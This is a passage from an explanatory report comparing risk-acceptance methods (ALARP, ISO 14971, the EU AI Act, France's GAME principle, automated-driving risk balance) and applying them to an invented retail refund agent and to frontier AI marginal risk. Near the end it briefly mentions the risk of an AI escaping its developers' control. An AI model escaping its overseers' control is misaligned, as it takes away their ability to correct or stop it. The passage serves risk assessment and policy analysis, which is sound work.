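HSE's numerical limits apply only to death, and the 1974 Act covers health, safety and welfare. The law already applies to AI within those subjects, and HSE's board noted in January 2026 that employers must manage the workplace risks of using it (HSE, 2026). That duty covers an agent that directs forklift traffic in a warehouse, but usually not one that sends a customer's address to a stranger. A company that wants bands for privacy or financial loss therefore has to find a substitute for HSE's limits.

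The simplest substitute is money. At HSE's 2003 price, a death counts for about 267 times as much as a £5,000 disclosure, so the limit for disclosures can be 267 times as high. This raises the public's upper limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 disclosure for every 37 customers a year. The refund agent could disclose the data of 13,000 customers annually and remain in the tolerable band, and about 130 disclosures a year would be broadly acceptable. Few customers would agree, and the press and the data protection authority would soon contact a retailer with that record. Multiplying by price gives an average loss, but it does not measure how often people will tolerate a breach of trust.

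For chemicals at work, HSE often could not convert years of exposure into a probability of death, so it defined tolerability bands without using that probability. In the system HSE described in 2001, a maximum exposure limit applied to substances with serious effects and no known safe level. Regulators set the limit at a level employers could reasonably achieve in the jobs where exposure was hardest to control, and every employer then had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. Less hazardous substances had an exposure standard, a level that posed minimal risk to health and that employers could meet through good practice.

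A maximum disclosure rate for customer-service agents could work in the same way. Retailers whose customers often share names and addresses would show what is achievable in hard conditions, and all retailers would have to do at least that well. No single retailer has the data to set such a limit, so a regulator or trade body would have to collect disclosure rates from many companies, using the same definition of a disclosure.

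### Good practice that is still forming

HSE can usually avoid explicit calculations because decades of codes and standards have settled how a guard or a ventilation system should be designed. ONR cautions that good practice is less helpful in novel circumstances, where it is usually only the starting point for a more detailed argument. AI agents are still novel in this sense. The coded checks on tool calls that Hong and colleagues tested are a strong candidate for good practice. Merely instructing the model to verify identity would not be good enough just because most retailers did it.

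Good practice for agents may also go out of date quickly. Requiring a person to approve every payment is sensible for a model that errs once in 30 conversations, but wasteful for one that errs once in 10,000. A check on photographs of damaged goods may become worthless once customers can generate convincing fakes. HSE expects operators to keep good practice under review, which for agents probably means at every change of model. In the meantime, companies have to rely more on explicit comparisons of risk and cost, and they have little operating data for making them.

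### When the severity swamps the sum

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a difficulty that existential catastrophe poses for ALARP, and the difficulty remains even if the severity is treated as finite. At HSE's 2003 price per death, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be valued at about £10,700 trillion. If a developer puts the chance of this at one in a billion a year, then with a disproportion factor of 10 it should spend up to £107 million a year to remove the risk. If it puts the chance at one in a million, the figure becomes £107 billion. No testing programme could tell those two probabilities apart, so the spending limit depends on which one the developer assumes.

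Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of rare events, but they could analyse how valves, pumps and protection systems fail. HSE used such analyses to put the chance of an uncontrolled release from plant failure at around one in a million a year. It then allowed for factors it could not quantify, which raised the estimate by a factor of less than ten. Nobody has a comparable analysis of how an AI model might cause a catastrophe, or a defensible way to limit the allowance for what such an analysis would miss.

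When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on its consequences. If nobody can find a control that they would trust in practice, HSE considers a ban. Britain prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it causes cancer and exposure is very hard to control. This part of the framework seems more applicable to extreme risks from AI than the disproportion factor. Under it, a developer has to show that a control works before any argument about its cost.

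### "Technically feasible" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses different wording for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A retailer's refund agent probably falls outside this category. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life so that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, control those it cannot eliminate, and give the system's users information and, where appropriate, training.

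Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because "technically feasible" is close to the "physically possible" test that Asquith rejected in 1949. If the Act covered the refund agent, the retailer would have to add the identity check whether it cost £60,000 or £6 million a year, since it could build the check at either price. Other parts of the article may allow cost to be considered. Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and paragraph 4 refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

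Scholars were already debating this when the draft Act required risks to be reduced "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called that criterion unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits, and they wanted regulators and affected people to have a say in which risks are acceptable. The argument for the strict reading is that the Act protects fundamental rights, and saving a company money is a poor reason to expose a job applicant to discrimination. But almost any system could be made slightly safer at enormous cost, so a provider that followed the wording literally might never finish reducing risk.

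The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Unless a court or an official standard settles the meaning of Article 9 before the duties apply, a provider that rejects a feasible design change purely on cost will take a legal risk, even if the cost is grossly disproportionate and British law would excuse the refusal.

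## Weighing residual risk against benefit: the medical device model

The British ALARP test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Medical device rules also compare the risk that remains with the device's benefit. Radiotherapy can inflame a patient's skin however carefully the hospital runs the machine, but doctors accept this because the treatment may save the patient's life.

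The main standard is ISO 14971, first published in 2000 and now in its third edition (2019). Jos van Vroonhoven, convener of the working group behind the standard, describes its process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable, and the standard governs how the manufacturer reaches and records that decision. The American edition, from the medical technology association AAMI (2019), suggests that makers of other products could use the process, and it counts damage to data as harm.

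### From policy to hazardous situation

Top management first sets a policy for choosing acceptance criteria, based on regulations, international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. The manufacturer then writes the criteria for a particular device into a risk management plan. In the invented example, the retailer's policy might be to disclose customers' data no more often than the best retailers do. In its plan, the retailer might then set a limit of one disclosure every two years.

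Next, the manufacturer works out how each hazard could lead to harm through a hazardous situation, which is a circumstance that exposes somebody or something to the hazard. The refund agent's access to customers' orders is a hazard. If the agent opens the wrong John Smith's order, that creates a hazardous situation, and harm follows if it reveals the contents.

The standard allows the manufacturer to split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

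P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the agent opens the wrong customer's order in 40 of its million conversations a year and reveals information from it in a quarter of those cases. P1 is 40 in a million and P2 is 0.25, which gives the 10 disclosures a year. The one-time code from the ALARP example lowers P1, while hiding addresses from the agent lowers P2. If the retailer logs wrong openings, it can also estimate P1 from those 40 events a year instead of from the 10 disclosures.

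One hazardous situation can lead to several kinds of harm, and van Vroonhoven wants manufacturers to assess each as a separate risk. The retailer's single figure of £5,000 per disclosure applies equally when a stranger learns that a customer bought a kettle, which does little damage, and when a violent former partner learns her new address, which may do a great deal.

### Controls and residual risk

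If a risk does not meet the criterion, the manufacturer must reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways to do this. The best is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, such as a refund tool that holds no addresses. Protective measures, such as the identity check, come second. Warnings, instructions and training come last.

An instruction in the agent's prompt not to reveal addresses has no obvious place in this ranking, but it probably belongs at the bottom. Although the retailer writes it for the model rather than for a user, it works like a warning because it helps only if the reader follows it.

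The manufacturer must verify that each control is in place and works, and check that it creates no new risk. For example, a one-time code creates a new risk if the phone number on file now belongs to somebody else.

The manufacturer then compares the residual risk with the criterion again. Suppose the identity check cuts disclosures to one a year, which is still twice the retailer's limit, and no further control is practicable. The standard allows a benefit-risk analysis only at this point. The manufacturer gathers data and literature to judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If they do not, it must modify the device or restrict its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. The retailer could similarly send customers with very common names to staff. If neither works, the manufacturer has to abandon the device.

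### Overall residual risk and feedback from use

Several small risks can add up to a large one, so the manufacturer must also judge the overall residual risk. If the retailer gave the agent 20 new tools and each added one disclosure every two years, every tool would meet the limit but customers would suffer 10 more disclosures a year. Van Vroonhoven also gives the example of a single control that covers two independent risks. If the identity check prevented both disclosures and refunds to the wrong person, an outage at the company that sends the codes would remove both protections.

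Under the 2007 edition, manufacturers first compared overall risk with the criteria and considered benefits only if the risk did not meet them. Since 2019, manufacturers have had to weigh overall residual risk against the benefits in every case, using a method and criteria they set in the plan. They must also disclose significant residual risks so that users can choose a different device.

After release, the manufacturer must actively collect information from users, suppliers and similar products. It reopens the analysis if it finds a new hazard or a risk that has become unacceptable, the benefits no longer outweigh the overall risk, or the state of the art has advanced. The benefits can shrink even when the device stays the same. If the refund agent's main benefit is a shorter wait and the retailer later hires enough staff to answer within two minutes, most of that benefit disappears.

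### Whose benefit counts

The 2019 edition was the first to define "benefit". It means a positive effect on an individual's health, or "a positive impact on patient management or public health". Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* traces the wording to European and American regulatory guidance. Under this definition, neither the manufacturer's profit nor a hospital's savings on wages is a benefit. Because the definition includes patient management, software that frees nurses' time could plausibly qualify if patients are seen sooner, but not if the hospital simply cuts the nurses' jobs.

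Suppose the refund agent saves the retailer £2 million a year and cuts customers' waiting time from ten minutes to one. Neither is a health benefit, but if customers take the place of patients, only the shorter wait supports accepting the risk. Cutting nine minutes from each of a million conversations saves customers 150,000 hours a year. The identity check takes 20 seconds of each conversation, which leaves a saving of about 144,000 hours, or 17 minutes for the average customer.

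With the check in place, that customer's expected loss is about 5p a year, with 1p from disclosures and 4p from the rare faulty update. Many people would accept that risk to save 17 minutes, so the agent probably passes. But if the retailer had already been answering customers within a minute, the agent would not benefit them, and the £2 million could not justify the risk to them.

### "As far as possible" in EU law

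The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) likewise requires that any risks be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines to mean as far as they can without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. They can therefore refuse a safety measure that would make the treatment worse, but the text gives them no right to refuse one for being expensive, since the definition does not mention cost.

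If this rule covered the refund agent, the retailer would have to install the identity check. The check uses less than 4% of the time customers save and prevents nine disclosures in ten, so it greatly improves the ratio. Neither its £60,000 price nor the disproportion factor would matter. The retailer would not have to make staff approve every reply if that brought the wait back to ten minutes, because customers would lose the whole benefit.

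Cost can still enter indirectly. The EU tells manufacturers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which depends partly on what other manufacturers could afford to build. Van Vroonhoven suggests that technical solutions in international standards can mark the point where manufacturers may stop reducing risk. This gives them some protection against endless demands for further reduction, but it does not help when a measure is so expensive that the manufacturer would withdraw the device. Patients would then avoid the device's risks but lose the treatment.

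The AI Act's test for residual risk repeats some of the device regulation's wording, but the Act has no comparable definition that ties "technically feasible" to the benefit for the people exposed.

### Should a company's savings count?

The case for applying the medical restriction to commercial agents is that customers bear the harm while the company keeps the savings. If savings counted in full, the retailer could weigh its £2 million in savings against harm valued at £5,000 per disclosure and justify 400 disclosures a year. A competitor that saved only £20,000 could justify four, even if it served its customers at least as well. The test would also reject very few agents, because almost every commercial agent saves its owner money.

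Medical devices exist to improve health, while a refund agent exists largely to save money. The retailer can also repay many of the losses the agent causes, but money cannot fully compensate for a physical injury. Some useful agents, such as one that matches suppliers' invoices to orders, offer customers no direct benefit, so they could fail a strict medical test even if the company bore almost all the losses itself.

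Savings may also reach customers through lower prices. If the retailer passed on the whole £2 million, each customer would gain an average of £4 a year, far more than the 5p of expected loss.

General standards for AI risk management are written from the company's point of view. As ISO (2026) notes in the final draft of its guidance on machine learning in medical devices, they define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a definition that suits business decisions. The definition covers objectives such as cutting costs, but it does not determine which risks a company may impose on its customers.

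A reasonable compromise is to weigh each party's losses only against its own gains. The retailer's savings can justify its £200,000 of wrong refunds, because it pays for those itself. Disclosures harm customers, so only benefits to customers should count in justifying them. Lower prices could count if the retailer can show that it cut them. This keeps the medical restriction for harm to other people and lets a company take risks with its own money.

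### Guidance for machine learning

In 2023, AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) jointly published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, as AAMI TIR34971 in the United States and BS/AAMI 34971 in Britain. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* explains that the two organisations built on ISO 14971 because manufacturers and regulators worldwide already used it. According to AAMI (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recognised the 2022 report that the guidance is based on.

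An international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, followed in June 2026. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds hazards specific to machine learning, such as biased training data and users who trust the output too much. The final draft separates a model's acceptance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk, and calls for manufacturers to set the model's criteria before testing. The distinction matters for agents such as the refund agent, which gets the refund right in 99.5% of conversations. That rate could satisfy an accuracy target, but it doesn't measure disclosures.

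According to ISO's published abstract, the guidance does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI. The abstract of an August 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) had no such exclusion. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because language models fit the guidance's own definition of machine learning. A manufacturer that used a language model only to sort cases into a few categories would also have to decide for itself whether the guidance applied.

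NSF also points out that the guidance assumes a limited range of outputs and a correct answer to test against. A biopsy can show whether software was right about a tumour, but many different replies to a grieving patient could be good. The refund agent falls in between, because an assessor can check the amount it paid against the order but will find it much harder to score the conversation that led to the payment.

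### How the FDA has treated generative AI

The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). At that meeting, FDA staff said they apply the principles of ISO 14971 throughout a device's life, and that the balance of benefit and risk depends on the device's intended use.

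The committee then discussed a hypothetical therapy device built on a language model. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a first version that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The committee expected it to give patients earlier and broader access to treatment, especially in rural areas. It also expected the device to invent information and miss cues that a human therapist would notice.

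The FDA then widened the intended use in steps, first to sale without a prescription, then to diagnosis without a clinician, then to several conditions, and finally to children and adolescents. The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression, and it wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. The balance of risk and benefit would change with these steps even if much of the software stayed the same. Under the first version, a doctor examines the patient for physical causes of the symptoms, but a person who buys the device in a shop may never have that examination.

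In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). It outlines a risk framework with two axes, clinical significance and autonomy (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Before release, a device might undergo a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings.

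Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefit and risk before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would bring useful devices to patients sooner but make early users part of the test. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

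The paper sets no requirements. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to at least two generative systems that draft chest X-ray reports. This status eases development and review but does not permit sale. A radiologist reviews the drafts from both systems.

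### When the intended use is open

Benefit-risk analysis needs a stated use, because the use determines who gains, who is at risk and what they would otherwise have done. A general-purpose agent may draft a complaint for one person and explain a prescription to the next. Its developer has no complete list of uses across which to add up benefits and risks, and no common unit for comparing an hour saved with a dangerous dose.

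Adding up the risks and benefits of all uses together can also hide a bad use behind a good one. Suppose a general assistant saves people five minutes in each of 990,000 conversations about shopping, and gives dangerous advice in 10 of another 10,000 conversations about medicines. Overall, it saves more than 8,000 hours for every dangerous answer. But the medical use, taken separately, harms or endangers one user in 1,000, and those users don't benefit from the time that shoppers save.

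A developer can assess the uses separately, but a conversation may move from one to another. According to Mondaq, the FDA raises this problem in its paper for devices that start by informing a patient and end by directing what the patient does. The FDA also questions whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes such advice any less directive. Restricting the intended use, as is done for medical devices, works only if people follow the restriction, and researchers told the FDA's committee in 2025 that people already use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support.

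The company that deploys an agent for a particular job can often weigh residual risk against benefit better than the model's developer can. A retailer, for example, knows how long its customers wait and can find out how often the agent discloses their data. When an assistant is open to any request, the developer may learn of some uses only from its logs, after people have taken the risk.

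## At least as safe as the existing system: the French GAME principle

French transport law compares the risk of a new system with that of one already in use, rather than with the new system's benefits, as medical device rules do. A city that builds a tram line must show that the line, taken as a whole, is at least as safe as comparable lines in service. French engineers call this principle GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"). Its older name is GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, describes it alongside Britain's ALARP and a German rule based on the death rate of children.

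GAME compares a new system with the existing one, so the regulator can use the existing system's accident record as the limit instead of deciding how many deaths a year are tolerable.

### What French law requires

Article 3 of a 2017 decree sets out the rule for metros, trams and other guided transport. It applies to new systems and to changes in existing ones, and it protects passengers, operating staff and third parties. The comparison must take account of operating experience and of progress in the "rules of the art" (current standards and technical guidance), so the reference gets stricter as engineering improves.

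STRMTG, the state body that oversees this transport, explains the method in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). A project must first follow any binding regulations and should then rely on recognised standards. It may compare its system with an existing one only if no suitable standard exists. Without a standard or a comparison, it must analyse the risk of each potential accident, for example by the method in EN 50126.

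The reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. A project cannot gain approval by matching an unsafe system. The reference system must also have similar functions and operating conditions, so a metro is compared with another metro. The project must identify and address every difference between the two systems. STRMTG considers a purely numerical demonstration unsuitable for a whole transport system, because too many factors interact.

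A decree of June 2021 extended GAME to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles on fixed routes (cited in STRMTG, 2022). STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) adds automated freight. Every route needs its own safety analysis because traffic and street layout differ between routes. The reference for an automated system must normally be another automated system, so an operator usually cannot use the safety record of human bus drivers. If no comparable system exists, the law allows a specific safety study instead.

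### The European and German alternatives

The European Commission's 2013 railway regulation lets the company that proposes a change choose between codes of practice, a reference system and an explicit risk estimate. The independent assessor may not impose one. A reference system must be "proven in use" and safe enough that the authorities would still approve it today. The second condition excludes an old signalling system that remains in service only because nobody has replaced it.

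The regulation also guards against a gradual decline in safety. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough for the full process, it must consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant at the time. Under this rule, a retailer that rewrote its agent's prompt every week would have to assess the year's 52 edits together.

Germany's rule, minimum endogenous mortality, needs no existing railway for comparison. It starts from the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, whose death rate EN 50126 puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system must not add noticeably to that rate. The rule assumes that each person encounters about 20 technical systems and allows each system a twentieth of the rate:

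2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵

This gives yearly limits of one death per 100,000 people, one serious injury per 10,000, and one minor injury per 1,000.

The division by 20 would cause trouble for AI agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that people would tolerate a 1 in 500 chance each year that some company discloses their data to a stranger, and that each person deals with 20 companies. Each company may then impose a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the refund agent passes, with a risk of 1 in 50,000. If people later deal with 200 agents, the allowance falls to 1 in 100,000 and the same agent fails. A retailer can't control how many agents its customers deal with, or know the number with much confidence.

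### The refund agent compared with staff

In the invented example, the retailer's human staff are the obvious reference. The result depends on which losses the retailer adds together before comparing them.

| Losses compared (invented figures) | Agent, expected loss a year | Staff, expected loss a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | £270,000 | £410,000 | Pass |
| Wrong refunds and disclosures | £250,000 | £410,000 | Pass |
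| Disclosures only | £50,000 | £10,000 | Fail |
| Faulty update only | £20,000 | £0 | Fail |

The agent passes by a wide margin when all losses are added together. It could disclose the data of 37 customers a year, compared with the staff's two, and still cause a smaller total loss because it avoids 5,000 wrong refunds.

STRMTG would not accept the total, because for guided transport it forbids a project to offset a shortfall on collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with gains on individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. It does so because collective accidents are severe and because of how the public reacts to them. The faulty update is the refund agent's equivalent of a collective accident, so fewer wrong refunds cannot make up for it. The ban does not cover trades between individual risks, so a project could still offset disclosures against refunds. STRMTG does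 not repeat the ban in the corresponding passage on automated road transport, but an operator that relies on a reference system must show for each difference from that system that safety has not declined.

Staff have no equivalent of the faulty update, so a strict comparison requires the agent's risk of one to be zero, which no precaution can achieve. STRMTG, however, allows an operational measure to make a structural weakness acceptable. The retailer could apply each update to 1,000 accounts and check them before continuing. A faulty update would then cost £20,000 instead of £1 million, provided the check catches it. The identity check from the ALARP example would cut disclosures from ten a year to one, below the staff's two. With both measures, the agent would be better than staff on refunds and disclosures, and its bulk failure would be small enough to repair.

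### Should one hazard pay for another?

There is a good case for allowing some compensation between hazards, because new technology rarely keeps the old hazards in the same proportions. A rule against increasing any hazard would exclude an agent that prevented 5,000 wrong refunds but caused one extra disclosure, even though customers as a group might well prefer that agent.

But the total depends on the value assigned to each harm. If the retailer valued each disclosure at more than £22,500 instead of £5,000, the agent's expected loss would exceed the staff's. Adding the losses together also gives a guess the same weight as a well-measured gain. The retailer can count thousands of wrong refunds, but its figure of one faulty update every 50 years is an estimate of something it may never have seen. If the true interval were six years, the agent's expected loss would rise to about £417,000 and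 the agent would fail the comparison.

Even if faulty updates came every six years on average, the retailer would have about a 70% chance of seeing none in the first two years of operation. The French waiting period is therefore useful for frequent failures but provides little evidence about rare ones. It makes sense to let the agent's record on refunds offset other frequent, measurable losses of a similar kind, and to judge the faulty update separately.

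STRMTG also does not let a tram project offset its risks with the lives it may save by drawing people out of cars, which are more dangerous. Otherwise almost any tram would pass, and standards would fall over time. By the same logic, a retailer could not excuse its agent's disclosures by arguing that quick refunds keep customers away from fraudulent "refund help" websites.

### When there is no reference system

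Many agents have no obvious predecessor. For example, a company may ask an agent to read 40,000 old contracts overnight and email every supplier whose terms have expired. Employees could have done this in principle, but nobody would have paid them to, so there is no record of how often they contact the wrong supplier.

French law permits different references for different parts of a system. The company could compare the agent's reading with the work of paralegals and its emailing with existing mailing software. STRMTG warns that proving each part safe does not prove the whole system safe, and it asks projects that use several references to pay particular attention to the interfaces. This warning applies well to agents such as this one, where a small misreading becomes harmful because the agent immediately acts on it 300 times.

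STRMTG's *Technical Guide for "GAME" demonstration for ARTS* prescribes a detailed risk analysis for innovative functions with no applicable standard or acceptable reference. The company must then estimate the risk and justify a limit, which a comparison with an existing system was supposed to make unnecessary.

In other cases the old process exists but nobody recorded its failures. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies often lack "ground truth", or reliable knowledge of which decisions were correct. Outcomes may arrive late or never, checking them may cost too much, and people may regard a long-standing process as safe only by convention. The paper proposes assessing the difference between the old and new systems without ground truth.

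A simple version of this idea would work for refunds. Suppose staff and the agent each decide the same 10,000 past requests and disagree on 130. Investigators find that staff were wrong in 90 of these and the agent in the other 40. The agent therefore makes 50 fewer errors per 10,000 requests. Nobody needs to check the 9,870 requests on which they agreed, because any errors they share don't affect the difference. However, this method does not show whether either system is good enough, and 10,000 requests will probably include no disclosures.

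Even a well-documented reference system may disappear. Two years after the agent takes over, most of the experienced staff may have left, and the retailer will compare its next model with the current one. If each new model makes 5% more errors than the last, and the retailer accepts it because the difference seems minor, the error rate will double after about 14 replacements.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

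Developers of the most capable AI models make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) link marginal risk assessment to GAMAB and consider it sensible in general. Catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability well, but testers can measure whether a model helps people more than an internet search does.

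But developers choose different baselines. In their policies as of October 2025, Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and tools such as internet search, while Microsoft also included other companies' freely downloadable models. Meta asked whether a catastrophe would be impossible without "this particular model". If Meta's test is read literally, two equally dangerous models would both pass, because each would make the catastrophe possible without the other.

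Of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by then, at least six referred to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar exception, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

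The argument has some merit, because one company's refusal achieves little if criminals can use an equally capable model elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can measure a rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately enough. Criminals may also not know about the rival's model, or may do more damage by using both models together. The argument fails for accidents such as harmful health advice, because these accidents increase with the number of users.

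Under GAME, a tram builder cannot justify omitting a brake by pointing to another city's trams that lack one, because the reference system must itself be acceptably safe. A French project also needs an outside body to accept its reference system, while an AI developer can often choose one without such approval.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which one they used. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, suppose there would be 100 serious cyberattacks a year without these models, and each new model raises the current number by 5%. Each increase looks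 small, but after ten releases there are 163 attacks a year.

A fixed baseline would expose this. If developers had to keep attacks within 20% of the original 100, the fourth release would fail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a fixed baseline. It first estimates what the risk would be if language models weren't used, based on historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then adds the effect of AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each of a company's open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with the one before it, because the risk could grow exponentially.

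Even with a fixed baseline, somebody has to limit the total number of attacks across all developers. If ten developers each add 10 attacks to the original 100, each can claim a 10% increase although the total has doubled. A baseline from 2023 also becomes a poor guide to what one more release would change, because it leaves out the models and defences that have appeared since. Developers could reasonably estimate the effect of a release against current conditions, and use the fixed baseline to decide whether the total is acceptable.

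*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the increase in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Some hazards also have no baseline. No AI could escape its developers' control before capable AI existed, so all of that risk is an increase, and a comparison adds nothing to an absolute limit.

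The retailer's case is easier because it can keep the staff's record of 10,000 wrong refunds and two disclosures a year as a fixed baseline after the staff have gone, and measure every new model against it. If other retailers' agents later bring disclosures close to zero, the retailer should tighten the baseline, as French law requires when the rules of the art advance.

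## Positive risk balance in automated driving

A new technology has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than whatever it replaces. For automated cars, that means causing less harm than human drivers do. GAME, by contrast, normally compares an automated shuttle with another automated system.

### From an ethics rule to vehicle law

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Under the second, licensing automated systems is "not justifiable unless" they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. A positive risk balance is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The same rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations.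 The third rule accepts residual risks that technology cannot avoid, provided the balance is fundamentally positive.

The commission wrote the ninth rule, which prohibits offsetting victims against one another, for accidents that a car can no longer avoid, where the software might otherwise select a victim by age or sex. The prohibition seems to rule out adding up harm across a whole population only if it is read without that context. Even for these accidents, the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

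ISO took up the idea in ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report that used "positive risk balance" for the expectation that automated vehicles will crash less on average than human drivers. ISO has since withdrawn that report and replaced it with ISO/TS 5083, which dates from April 2025 and is already listed for revision (ISO, 2025). The contents list in ISO's *Road vehicles* puts "quantitative risk balance" among the "example solutions" for setting acceptance criteria, under a separate heading from the requirements, so a developer can apparently choose another criterion.

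EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also lets the manufacturer set the acceptance criteria, but the manufacturer must take into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit.

British law sets a higher standard than average human driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, courts already judge human drivers by this standard. The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without automated vehicles. This amounts to a positive risk balance, though the Act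 does not use the term. The principles are not yet final. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* describes ten draft principles, on which consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show through a safety case that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. According to a record of the March session published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. The trend since 2017 has been to treat positive risk balance as one piece of evidence among several.

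### How to compute the balance

The basic calculation compares two rates:

Reduction = 1 − (automated crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

Most of the work goes into making the rates comparable, because crash rates vary greatly by location. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research*, a reprint of a company post, that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. Comparing an automated car with the national average would therefore make it look too safe in Boston and too dangerous in Memphis. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also adjusts for location within each city by weighting the human crash rate according to where its own cars drive.

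Time of day matters too. On weekdays between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crash two to five times as often per mile as average, and at weekends up to six times as often. Those hours account for only about 1.5% of human mileage, but a taxi service does a much larger share of its driving at night.

Researchers also separate crashes by severity, because a single count would treat a scraped bumper the same as a death. Waymo reports separate rates for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries (including deaths), using the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. Reporting separate rates avoids having to weight each harm, but if one rate rose while another fell, somebody would still have to decide whether the balance was positive.

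Crash reporting also differs between automated and human drivers. US rules require operators of automated cars to report even small crashes, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo assumes 32%, which amounts to dividing the police count of human injury crashes by 0.68. Underreporting of minor damage is harder to correct for, because Waymo's page gives both 60% and 69.7% as the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported. These figures would require multiplying the human count by 2.5 or 3.3, respectively.

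Crash rates and crashed-vehicle rates are easy to confuse. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the lower human figure makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

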